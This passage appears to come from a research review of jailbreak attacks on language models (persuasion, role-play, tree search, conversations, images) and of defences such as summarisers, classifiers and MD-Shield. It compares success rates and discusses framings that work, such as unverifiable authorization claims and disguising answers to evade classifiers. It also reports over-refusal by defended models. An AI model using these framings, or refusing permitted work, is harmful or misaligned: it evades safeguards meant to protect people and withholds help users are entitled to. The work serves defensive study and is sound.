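| Information and politics | 5.4% / 1.5% | 7.3% / 0.4% | 9.7% / 4.7% |
| Content and culture | 8.8% / 2.2% | 5.6% / 0.4% | 10.8% / 8.2% |
| Intellectual property | 3.3% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 4.9% / 5.3% |
| Advice and decisions | 5.0% / 2.5% | 5.9% / 0.6% | 10.9% / 8.2% |
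| Child safety | 18.6% / 2.9% | 10.2% / 0.1% | 5.5% / 4.6% |

Opus 4.8 is much weaker than the other models on cybersecurity, while Fable 5.1 is weakest in areas where it is easy to claim a plausible professional purpose, such as fraud and other economic crime. The models differ more sharply by subcategory. With tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8's highest rate was 26.7%, on phishing and ransomware; Fable 5's was 21.7%, on misinformation; and Fable 5.1's was 45.6%, on psychological manipulation.

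These peaks probably overstate the true rates a little, because some subcategories contain as few as 28 requests and the highest of 55 noisy figures is usually partly due to chance. The category rates are more reliable, since several of them are based on 700 requests or more.

An attack's average therefore depends on the mix of requests tested. Fable 5.1 would look almost immune to persuasion on a benchmark made up mostly of cybersecurity requests, but the most vulnerable of the three models on one about economic crime.

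### Whether role-play is solved

The six static templates almost never worked, but only one of them used role-play, in the style of DAN, and Franco gives no separate success rate for it. The other five used methods such as ciphers and splitting up the request.

Even if the role-play template had produced all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and all 17 on Fable 5, it would have worked on only 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of requests to Fable 5. This particular template is close to useless against both models, though nobody ran it on Fable 5.1.

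That result is much narrower than solving role-play. The PAP prompts may also contain role-play, and the attacker model in a tree search can invent characters and scenes. Those prompts aren't broken down by type, so role-play written for the particular request could account for anywhere from a few to most of their successes.

Results from an image-based attack suggest that old templates and new role-play can have opposite effects. *GAMBIT* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o a scrambled picture with a harmful question about it. On requests about self-harm, the question alone got a harmful answer 40.7% of the time. Adding the DAN template reduced this to 8.0%, while casting the model as a contestant in a competition raised it to 69.3%. A well-known template may now alert the model that something is wrong. GPT-4o is an old model, so the effects may differ in size on current ones, but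 they show why a failed template is poor evidence about role-play in general.

### Whether the newer model is easier to persuade

Persuasion worked on 0.42% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.63% to Fable 5.1, an 18-fold increase. However, Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later, with a different attacker model. Qwen3-32B wrote the prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Qwen3.8-27B wrote those for Fable 5.1. Both attackers had been modified to remove their refusals. Some of the increase could come from better-written prompts.

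The success of a jailbreak can depend heavily on which model carries it out. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models the same instructions to try to talk nine target models into answering 70 harmful requests. For 90% of the requests, DeepSeek-R1 got the most harmful kind of answer from at least one target, while Qwen3 235B did so for 12.9%. Qwen3 often explained its own tactics to the target or began defending against the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out.

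Franco acknowledges the problem and gives three reasons to think that the attacker doesn't explain everything:

- A better attacker should help all attacks about equally, but persuasion improved far more than tree search.
- A better attacker shouldn't make a target safer, yet the success of tree search on child-safety requests fell by almost half.
- The two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family.

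The argument from equal effects is weak. Tree search can make up for a clumsy writer by trying dozens of prompts and keeping the best, but PAP has only one chance, so better writing should help PAP more. Franco also says the gap between the two models among replies under tree search is exactly zero, but the study's own results are 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1.

The child-safety result shows that the target changed, but only for that subject and that attack. Persuasion became more successful in all ten categories, including child safety, where its success rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6%. A better attacker could explain a rise in every category, but so could a target that had become more trusting. As for similarity, Hagendorff and colleagues' results show that a model's size poorly predicts how well it attacks.

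Other evidence is consistent with Franco's conclusion. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, a related model covered in the same system card as Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, says that one of the model's relative weaknesses is accepting claims of authorization it cannot verify. Persuasive prompts often rely on such claims. Anthropic's tests did not involve Franco's attackers, but they also did not measure persuasion directly.

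Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but by an unknown amount. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco notes that nobody has done this. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 doesn't have this problem, because the same attacker wrote the prompts for both. In that comparison, persuasion succeeded about a seventh as often against the newer model.

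### Whether search beats framing

Tree search succeeded on 12 times as many requests as persuasion against Fable 5, nearly three times as many against Opus 4.8, and only 15% more against Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5.1, persuasion did better in three categories. The largest difference was for criminal and economic requests, where persuasion got 160 harmful answers and tree search got 115.

Tree search, like persuasion and role-play, works by framing. Its attacker model writes ordinary-language prompts with purposes, characters and hypothetical cases, and according to Franco, the attacks that survive do so by changing the context of a request rather than by encoding it. Tree search adds more attempts and a way of choosing among them.

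Much of tree search's success seems to come from the attempts alone. Franco reports that 52% of its successes on Fable 5 and 54% on Fable 5.1 came in the first round, before the attacker model had seen any response it could adapt to. The study nevertheless describes the successful attacks as adaptive and attributes their advantage to rewriting prompts after refusals, which can explain only about half of the successes.

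The first round also gives a fairer comparison with persuasion, although it can send three prompts per request instead of one. On Fable 5, it succeeded on roughly 2.6% of requests, about six times the rate for persuasion. Three attempts would not normally produce a sixfold advantage, so the attacker's freedom to choose any framing probably helped. On Fable 5.1, the first round succeeded on a little under 5% of requests, less than the 7.6% that PAP reached with a single prompt.

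Iterative refinement did slightly worse than tree search on Opus 4.8 overall, even though it can send more than twice as many prompts. This may be partly because false successes ended its searches early. Iterative refinement also covered fewer subjects, and on cybersecurity requests it did better than tree search, at 18.5% compared with 11.4%.

In the run against Fable 5.1, the attacker model also took over scoring replies during the tree search. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the successes the attacker model flagged, compared with 54% to 60% in the tree searches against the other two models. A scorer that flags only the clearest successes misses more of the doubtful ones, so tree search may have had a bigger lead on Fable 5.1 than the results suggest.

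For a developer, the main practical differences between the attacks are how many prompts they take and how easy they are to detect. A tree search sends a series of related prompts, many of which the model refuses, and a monitor might detect this pattern. A persuasive prompt that works the first time produces no such pattern. If single prompts succeed almost as often as searches, monitoring for repeated attempts will catch fewer of the successful attacks.

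### Persuasion and role-play on one small model

Qin and colleagues report results for persuasion and role-play on the same model, Qwen3-8B, as a starting point for testing defences. Qin and colleagues used existing collections of prompts as well as their own role-play cases. Without any added defence, the model gave harmful answers at these rates:

| Set of prompts | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Persuasive prompts (PAP) | 40.7% |
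| Jailbreaks that users had posted online | 14.2% |
| Role-play prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark | 6.6% |
| Qin and colleagues' role-play, cases held out from training | 25.8% |
| Qin and colleagues' role-play, characters held out from training | 7.8% |

Comparing PAP with SORRY-Bench doesn't show whether persuasion or role-play is the stronger method, because the two sets contain different requests. Persuasion appears about six times as effective in this comparison, but a set with milder requests, or with prompts that earlier models had already failed on, would score higher whatever method it used.

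The role-play rates also vary too much for any one to represent the whole method. Two sets built in the same way by the same researchers gave 25.8% and 7.8%, though the second seems to contain only about 90 cases. In the same paper's main experiment, Qwen3-8B complied in 73.5% of cases when it played a villain. Persuasion therefore looks far stronger or far weaker than role-play on this model, depending on which role-play set is used.

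The same caution applies to Franco's results, even though the requests were identical. PAP and tree search each implement a general idea in one way, with one attacker model and one set of instructions. A low success rate can mean the model resists persuasion or that this attacker is not very persuasive. Large differences between models under the same attack are easier to interpret, because the attacker's skill is the same for each.

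### Single prompts and conversations

All of Franco's persuasive prompts were single messages. In a conversation, an attacker can build up to a request gradually or respond to an objection. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single prompts with conversations on 15 commercial models. They used 2,006 single prompts for each model and a total of 6,986 attacks in conversations across all the models. The table gives the attack success rates for seven of the models.

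| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Attacks succeeded much more often in conversations than with single prompts against most of these models, but less often against Amazon's Nova models. Success rates for single prompts therefore don't reliably predict how safe a model will be in a longer exchange. The two settings used different test material, so some of the difference could come from the requests rather than the format. The figures for conversations are also less precise than their sample size suggests, because each conversation contained almost five attacks on average, and attacks within a conversation are likely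 to succeed or fail together.

Conley and Chang also compared five conversation strategies. Role-play succeeded most often, at 29.9% across all the models, and gradual escalation least often, at 20.0%. This is further evidence that role-play still works when it goes beyond a stock template. But for each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart, so the model mattered far more than the strategy.

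With reasoning switched on in Grok, the jailbreak success rate fell by 45 percentage points in conversations and 10 points for single prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues saw little or no such benefit when they switched reasoning on in Qwen3-14B. Conley and Chang say the two Grok versions differ in a single setting, but Grok's developer, xAI, may also have trained them differently.

Other studies report high success rates for persuasive conversations, but they do not show how much the conversation itself contributes. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that succeeded on 87.3% of requests to four small open models, compared with 63.6% for the best single-prompt method they tested. However, the attacker's first message alone succeeded on 63% to 71% of requests, depending on the model, and the other four turns added about 21 points on average. They did not compare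 the attacker with PAP.

Hagendorff and colleagues report a success rate of 97.1% in ten-turn conversations. 68 of the 70 requests got the most harmful kind of answer in at least one of 36 attacker-target pairings, so the figure is a poor guide to any particular model. DeepSeek-V3 gave such answers to 90% of the requests, o4-mini to 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 3%, counting a request if any of the four attackers succeeded.

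When the researchers sent the target models the same requests directly, no model gave the most harmful kind of answer to more than 4.3% of them. The increase to 90% can't be attributed to conversation alone, because the attackers also used persuasion and fiction. They flattered the target or built rapport in 85% of their messages, claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%, and described a hypothetical situation in 66%. A fairer control would be a single persuasive message written by the same attacker.

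### Text and images

Many current models also accept images, which give an attacker another place to put a harmful request. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) tested whether this makes models easier to jailbreak. They had 26 experienced testers write 363 prompts with images, plus a text-only equivalent of each. The testers used role-play or a hypothetical persona in 254 of the 726 prompts and persuasion in 124.

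Text was slightly more effective than images overall. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) then tested the same prompts on a newer model from each of the four developers. Human raters judged all the replies, and the table gives the share of prompts that succeeded.

| Developer | Earlier model, text / image | Newer model, text / image |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 30% / 9% | GPT-5: 26% / 27% |
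| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 12% / 5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 20% / 19% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B: 63% / 61% | Pixtral Large: 60% / 50% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus: 31% / 47% | Qwen Omni: 33% / 35% |

(One passage of the later paper gives much lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The figures here match the overall rates in the 2025 study.)

Adding an image made a large difference, in both directions, to some of the earlier models, but almost none to three of the newer ones. The overall increase for Claude is harder to interpret because the two rounds used different groups of raters, but this does not affect the comparison between text and images within a model. These results suggest that putting a request in an image does not, in itself, get around a current model's refusals any better than text does.

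Attacks designed for images can succeed much more often. Hu and colleagues report that the same attack succeeded within five tries on 92.1% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31.3% of requests to o4-mini, both reasoning models. A single safety classifier judged success.

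## Defences and their cost

Persuasion and role-play can only work if the model can work out what the attacker wants, so the harmful request has to stay recoverable from the text. Suppose a user hides a request for the ending of a detective novel inside a letter from a dying aunt. The model must still be able to infer that the user wants the ending, and its answer is only useful if it identifies the murderer. A defender can exploit this weakness by ignoring the story around the request and checking the request or the answer for harm.

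The user's real purpose is much harder to recover, so a defence that discards the framing discards true reasons along with false ones.

### Restating the request

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues tested several defences against PAP. The models are now old, but the results show which kinds of defence work against this attack. The table gives the share of 50 requests that still got a harmful answer when the attacker could try up to 400 prompts per request. The last column gives GPT-4's score out of 10, where reported, on MT-bench, a test of ordinary conversation.

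| Defence | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's MT-bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Reword the prompt | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Split words into unusual pieces | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Drop parts of the prompt at random | 82% | 84% | 80% | – |
| Insert random characters | 92% | 88% | 86% | – |
| Ask whether the reply is harmful (RAIN) | 60% | 70% | 88% | – |
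| Tell the model to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summarise the prompt | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summarise it with a trained model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

Dropping or inserting characters did little to stop persuasive prompts because an argument still works with a few typos. Researchers designed these defences for meaningless computed suffixes, which often stop working when a few characters change. Zeng and colleagues didn't test filters that look for improbable text, since persuasive prompts read like normal writing.

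Rewording did better, perhaps because it sometimes lost part of the argument. Summarising removes the argument on purpose. One model reduces the prompt to its central question, and the target model sees only that question. GPT-4 did this without special training and cut the attack success rate against GPT-4 to 46%. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 to summarise, using 50 persuasive prompts paired with the original requests. They added 50 harmless instructions so that it wouldn't learn to find a harmful request in every prompt.

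The trained summariser cut the success rate to 2%, but this is close to a best case. The 50 persuasive prompts used to train it came from the same pool that the researchers had used to train the attacker, so its training had already covered the attacker's style. The summariser also made GPT-4 noticeably worse at ordinary conversation, presumably because a summary leaves out details that users want the model to take into account.

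Telling GPT-4 that it was not easily persuaded cut the number of successful attacks by more than half and barely reduced response quality. On these figures, it offered the best trade-off between protection and quality, although an attacker with 400 prompts still succeeded on 38% of requests.

### Judging the answer

RAIN, one of the methods in the table, barely reduced the success of persuasion attacks on GPT-4. It uses a model to check whether a reply is harmful without giving that model the prompt. This should work well against persuasion, because the persuasive argument is in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues suggest that one reason for the weak result was that the checker's instructions included none of the policies or scoring rules that they gave their own judge.

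Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, instead give the checker a role. They tell the target model that it is also a mother and a school principal before it answers. Two critics, one in each role, then review the answer. If either objects, the model uses the criticism to revise the answer, for up to two rounds.

On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of adversarial prompts, the roles alone cut DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe answers from 81.4% to 59.0%, and the critics cut it further, to 3.6%. Critics with a list of safety principles instead of the roles cut it only to 32.0%. The checking is also fairly quick. With Qwen3-8B on another benchmark, two rounds with two critics added about 0.7 seconds to an average response time of 3.7 seconds.

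The choice of role seems to matter less than having one. Zhou and colleagues tried 29 roles on Qwen3-8B without critics, and the share of safe answers ranged from 73.0% to 78.5%, compared with 54.0% for no role. "Mother" tied for first place with "father", "principal", "teacher" and "scientist". The researchers argue that concrete roles work better than abstract ones because "mother" beat "parent", but the difference was four prompts out of 200.

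Zhou and colleagues report no test of over-refusal, and one of their examples suggests a problem. Asked how someone might try to discredit legitimate voices of dissent, a model following safety principles mentioned misinformation and censorship. The model with the two roles refused, citing its values as a mother and a principal. Zhou and colleagues count the refusal as the better answer, but a journalist or a politics student could easily need the first model's answer. They also rightly remark that content safe for children is generally safe, but this is a poor standard for a model that mostly serves adults.

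### Classifiers around the model

Large laboratories also use classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and can block them. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of these classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

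That version examined prompts and answers separately, which attackers could exploit by having the model disguise its answers. In one case, the model called chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. Anthropic's newer classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, which cut human testers' successful attacks by more than half. Although a fictional framing shouldn't excuse a harmful answer, a classifier may have to read that framing to interpret the answer correctly.

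Reading both sides of every conversation increased computing use by 50%. To reduce this, Anthropic added a first stage that needs little computing, called a probe, which looks for signs of harm in the main model's internal activity. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the stage that needs more computing, and the whole system adds about 1% to computing use. Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its answers. Experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues support this for role-play, since small open models still represented the harm in a request internally when a wrapper had stopped them from refusing it.

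Testers made 198,000 attempts against the new system and found one serious vulnerability. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on many requests. But classifiers only protect against requests on subjects their rules cover. Anthropic describes these classifiers mainly as a defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but persuasion worked best against Claude Fable 5.1 on criminal and economic requests.

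### Training the model to reject the excuse

A developer can also change how the target model responds to the framing. MD-Shield, a defence that Qin and colleagues based on the "knowing but doing" pattern, trains the model to recognise and reject the argument that it must comply to stay in character.

They began with cases in which a villain or other character had given a harmful answer. To rewrite each case, GPT-4 first wrote a reasoning trace in which the character feels the pull to comply, checks whether the answer could do harm in the real world, and rejects staying in character as a reason to give it. Then it wrote a refusal in the character's own voice. A thief might decline out of professional pride, or a villain because the crime is beneath them. The refusals could not mention safety policies or that the speaker was an AI.

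The traces also sort requests into four kinds:

- **Real-world actionable:** the answer could help someone do serious harm, so the character refuses.
- **Soft harm:** the character offers a better alternative. Asked for a defamatory letter, one character proposes confronting the person lawfully, with evidence.
- **Dual use:** the information has both good and bad uses.
- **Fictional only:** the request makes sense only inside the story, like a magic spell, so the character goes along with it.

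After removing preachy and repetitive examples, the researchers had 180 left. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these, mixed with some harmless role-play so that the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

MD-Shield was compared with three other defences. STAR-1 was trained on 1,000 reasoning traces about safety rules and RealSafe-R1 on 15,000. SafePath only starts the model's reasoning trace with a short reminder to consider safety. Each cell in the table gives the share of prompts that got a harmful answer. For the role-play sets, this is followed by role fidelity, from 0 to 1.

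| Test set | Qwen3-8B | MD-Shield | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Trace, new cases | 25.8% / 0.95 | 8.6% / 0.98 | 10.9% / 0.96 | 5.0% / 0.93 | 33.0% / 0.98 |
| MD-Trace, new characters | 7.8% / 0.97 | 4.4% / 0.94 | 3.3% / 0.96 | 3.3% / 0.94 | 8.9% / 0.99 |
| SORRY-Bench role-play | 6.6% / 0.92 | 2.3% / 0.91 | 2.7% / 0.43 | 5.2% / 0.70 | 8.7% / 0.91 |
| PAP | 40.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 35.3% |
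| Jailbreaks posted online | 14.2% | 4.8% | 9.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |

MD-Shield greatly reduced harmful answers to persuasion, although its training examples were about role-play. This transfer is less surprising than it looks, because some requests in PAP may resemble ones in the training examples. Qin and colleagues call PAP an external benchmark, but the MD-Trace tasks came from it.

RealSafe-R1 was safer than MD-Shield on four of the five sets. MD-Shield's advantage is that it stays in character, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from SORRY-Bench, where STAR-1's fidelity fell to 0.43. On MD-Trace, every model's fidelity was at least 0.93. Some of the safety differences are also tiny. The PAP percentages are consistent with a set of 150 prompts and, if so, MD-Shield beat STAR-1 by one prompt. Still, MD-Shield came impressively close to RealSafe-R1 with so few examples.

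SafePath's reminder did almost nothing against persuasion, and harmful answers on the new MD-Trace cases increased. Qin and colleagues think models use the argument from character to override safety instructions in the prompt or trace. This is plausible because a safety reminder mainly helps a model identify harm, which these models had often done already, and doesn't counter the excuse that follows.

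Telling Llama-3.1-8B to look for such justifications and refute them also helped little, reducing harmful answers only from 44.3% to 35.5%. Training seems to work better than instructions, although the two tests used different models. Instructions may also work better against persuasion than against role-play. Telling GPT-4 to resist persuasion removed most of PAP's successes, but in role-play a safety instruction conflicts with an instruction to be someone else.

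### Over-refusal

A defence's success rate is hard to judge without knowing how the defence affects harmless requests. Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025) measured both for several defences on Llama-3.1-8B in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*. FalseReject is a benchmark for over-refusal, and MMLU is a broad set of exam questions.

| Version of the model | PAP succeeded | Refusals on FalseReject | MMLU score |
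|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20% | 42% | 61% |
| Told to reason step by step | 21% | 37% | 64% |
| Circuit Breaker | 14% | 93% | 53% |
| RATIONAL | 0% | 88% | 41% |
| RepBend | 2% | 22% | 62% |
| ERR | 0% | 60% | 56% |
| ERR, trained on whole conversations | 0% | 19% | 51% |

RATIONAL stopped every persuasive prompt, but it also refused 88% of the harmless requests and lost 20 points on the exam. A study that reported only how many attacks it stopped would have missed both drawbacks.

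ERR is the researchers' own defence. It trains the model to explain the issues around a harmful request, without practical instructions, where it would otherwise refuse. Asked to justify a theft, for example, it might discuss how different ethical theories view stealing, but not how to pick the lock. To leave ordinary answers alone, ERR makes its changes depend on a harm detector inside the model:

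$$y = W_0x + (g(x) + \epsilon)\,\Delta(x)$$

Here $W_0x$ is the normal output of one part of the model, $\Delta(x)$ is the change learned in safety training, $g(x)$ is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is an optional minimum strength for that change. If the detector's score and $\epsilon$ are both 0, the model works exactly as it did before that training.

The separation was incomplete in practice. The version trained on whole conversations lost ten points on MMLU, so the safety changes must have affected its answers to ordinary exam questions. Its low refusal rate may also overstate how helpful it is, because answering a harmless practical question with a discussion of ethics doesn't count as a refusal, even though it doesn't help the user. RepBend, an earlier method, arguably offers a better trade-off against PAP on this model, although it was weaker against the conversational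 attack that Chua and colleagues developed.

Classifiers also refuse some harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's newer system, reports that a 0.38% refusal rate on real traffic had limited the use of the first version. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newer version refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

An average like that can hide a much higher rate of mistaken refusals for a few people. If one harmless query in a hundred concerned a sensitive part of biology or chemistry, and all the mistaken refusals were of those queries, the people asking them would be refused 5% of the time.

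Over-refusal can also be deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block anyway, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only harmless material. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, which weaker models could also find. Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

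When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards redirected almost all biology queries to a less capable model, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An update in August 2026 cut these redirections by about 85%, mostly by letting Fable 5 answer everyday questions about health and education. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research. More accurate classifiers won't change this, because Anthropic has chosen to block those subjects.

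### Broken fiction

Generic refusals also disrupt the stories people write or play with models. For example, a model playing a pirate ends the scene if it starts talking about content policies. STAR-1's low fidelity score on SORRY-Bench reflects this kind of refusal, while MD-Shield avoids the problem by refusing in character.

A refusal in character can be hard to recognise as a refusal. If a thief declines a job out of professional pride, the natural next move in the story is to offer more money. An honest user may not realise that the model will never agree, and could look like a persistent attacker by raising the offer. Qin and colleagues tested only single prompts and acknowledge that long conversations might gradually weaken the defence.

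MD-Shield also changes the story by making villains less convincing, since they refuse every practical crime on principle, and models already played villains badly. The four-way sorting should limit this by leaving purely fictional evil alone, but the main comparison doesn't measure how often MD-Shield refuses harmless scenes.

### Reasons that a model cannot check

The most difficult drawback affects honest professionals. Zeng and colleagues give the example of police officers who need detailed information about drug smuggling to prevent it, but a smuggler could send exactly the same message. The summariser deletes the stated reason and so treats both alike, which leaves open whether a model should ignore every claim it can't verify.

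There is a good case for ignoring claims about the user, because false claims then can't change the model's answer. Attackers can copy any reason that reliably gets an answer, and PAP automates the copying. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous biological work look like ordinary research.

Most people who give a reason for a request are probably telling the truth, and legitimate work can look alarming. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A model that ignored everything users say about themselves would also ignore admissions of bad intent, which deserve to be believed because users seldom gain anything by inventing them.

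How much a claim is worth depends on who makes it:

$$\frac{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{dishonest} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{dishonest})} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{dishonest})}$$

Suppose 100 people ask for the ending of the detective novel, and 60 of them are teachers with essays to check. If 45 of the teachers mention this and 10 of the other 40 people pretend to be teachers, the claim raises the odds that the person asking is a teacher from 1.5 to 4.5. If the excuse spreads and 30 of the 40 use it, the odds fall back to 1.5 and the claim no longer helps the model identify teachers. A good excuse therefore loses its value as it spreads, even for the honest people who use it.

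Whether the model should answer also depends on the consequences of misjudging the user. If helping an honest user does good *B* and helping a dishonest one does harm *H*, answering is worthwhile when the odds that the user is honest are greater than *H*/*B*. A spoiled ending does little harm, so it is reasonable to accept the teacher's claim. For a biological weapon, *H* is so large that nothing a user could type would justify answering. The hard cases lie between these two, in subjects such as fraud prevention, toxicology and security testing.

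In those cases, a model can give the part of the answer that would be acceptable no matter who asked. OpenAI's safe-completion training and ERR's explanations are both meant to do this. This approach helps a student who wants to understand a type of fraud, but not an investigator who needs the details.

The company can also check the claim outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says the model is available only to organisations the company has vetted, and a separate programme gives verified life scientists less restrictive safeguards on several models. Verification makes the claim much harder for a dishonest user to copy, but it is slow and selective. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic says its Fable models will continue to block professional biology, while an access programme for life scientists has only just enrolled its first participants. An independent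 researcher with an equally good reason, but no institution to vouch for it, still faces the same safeguards as any unverified user.
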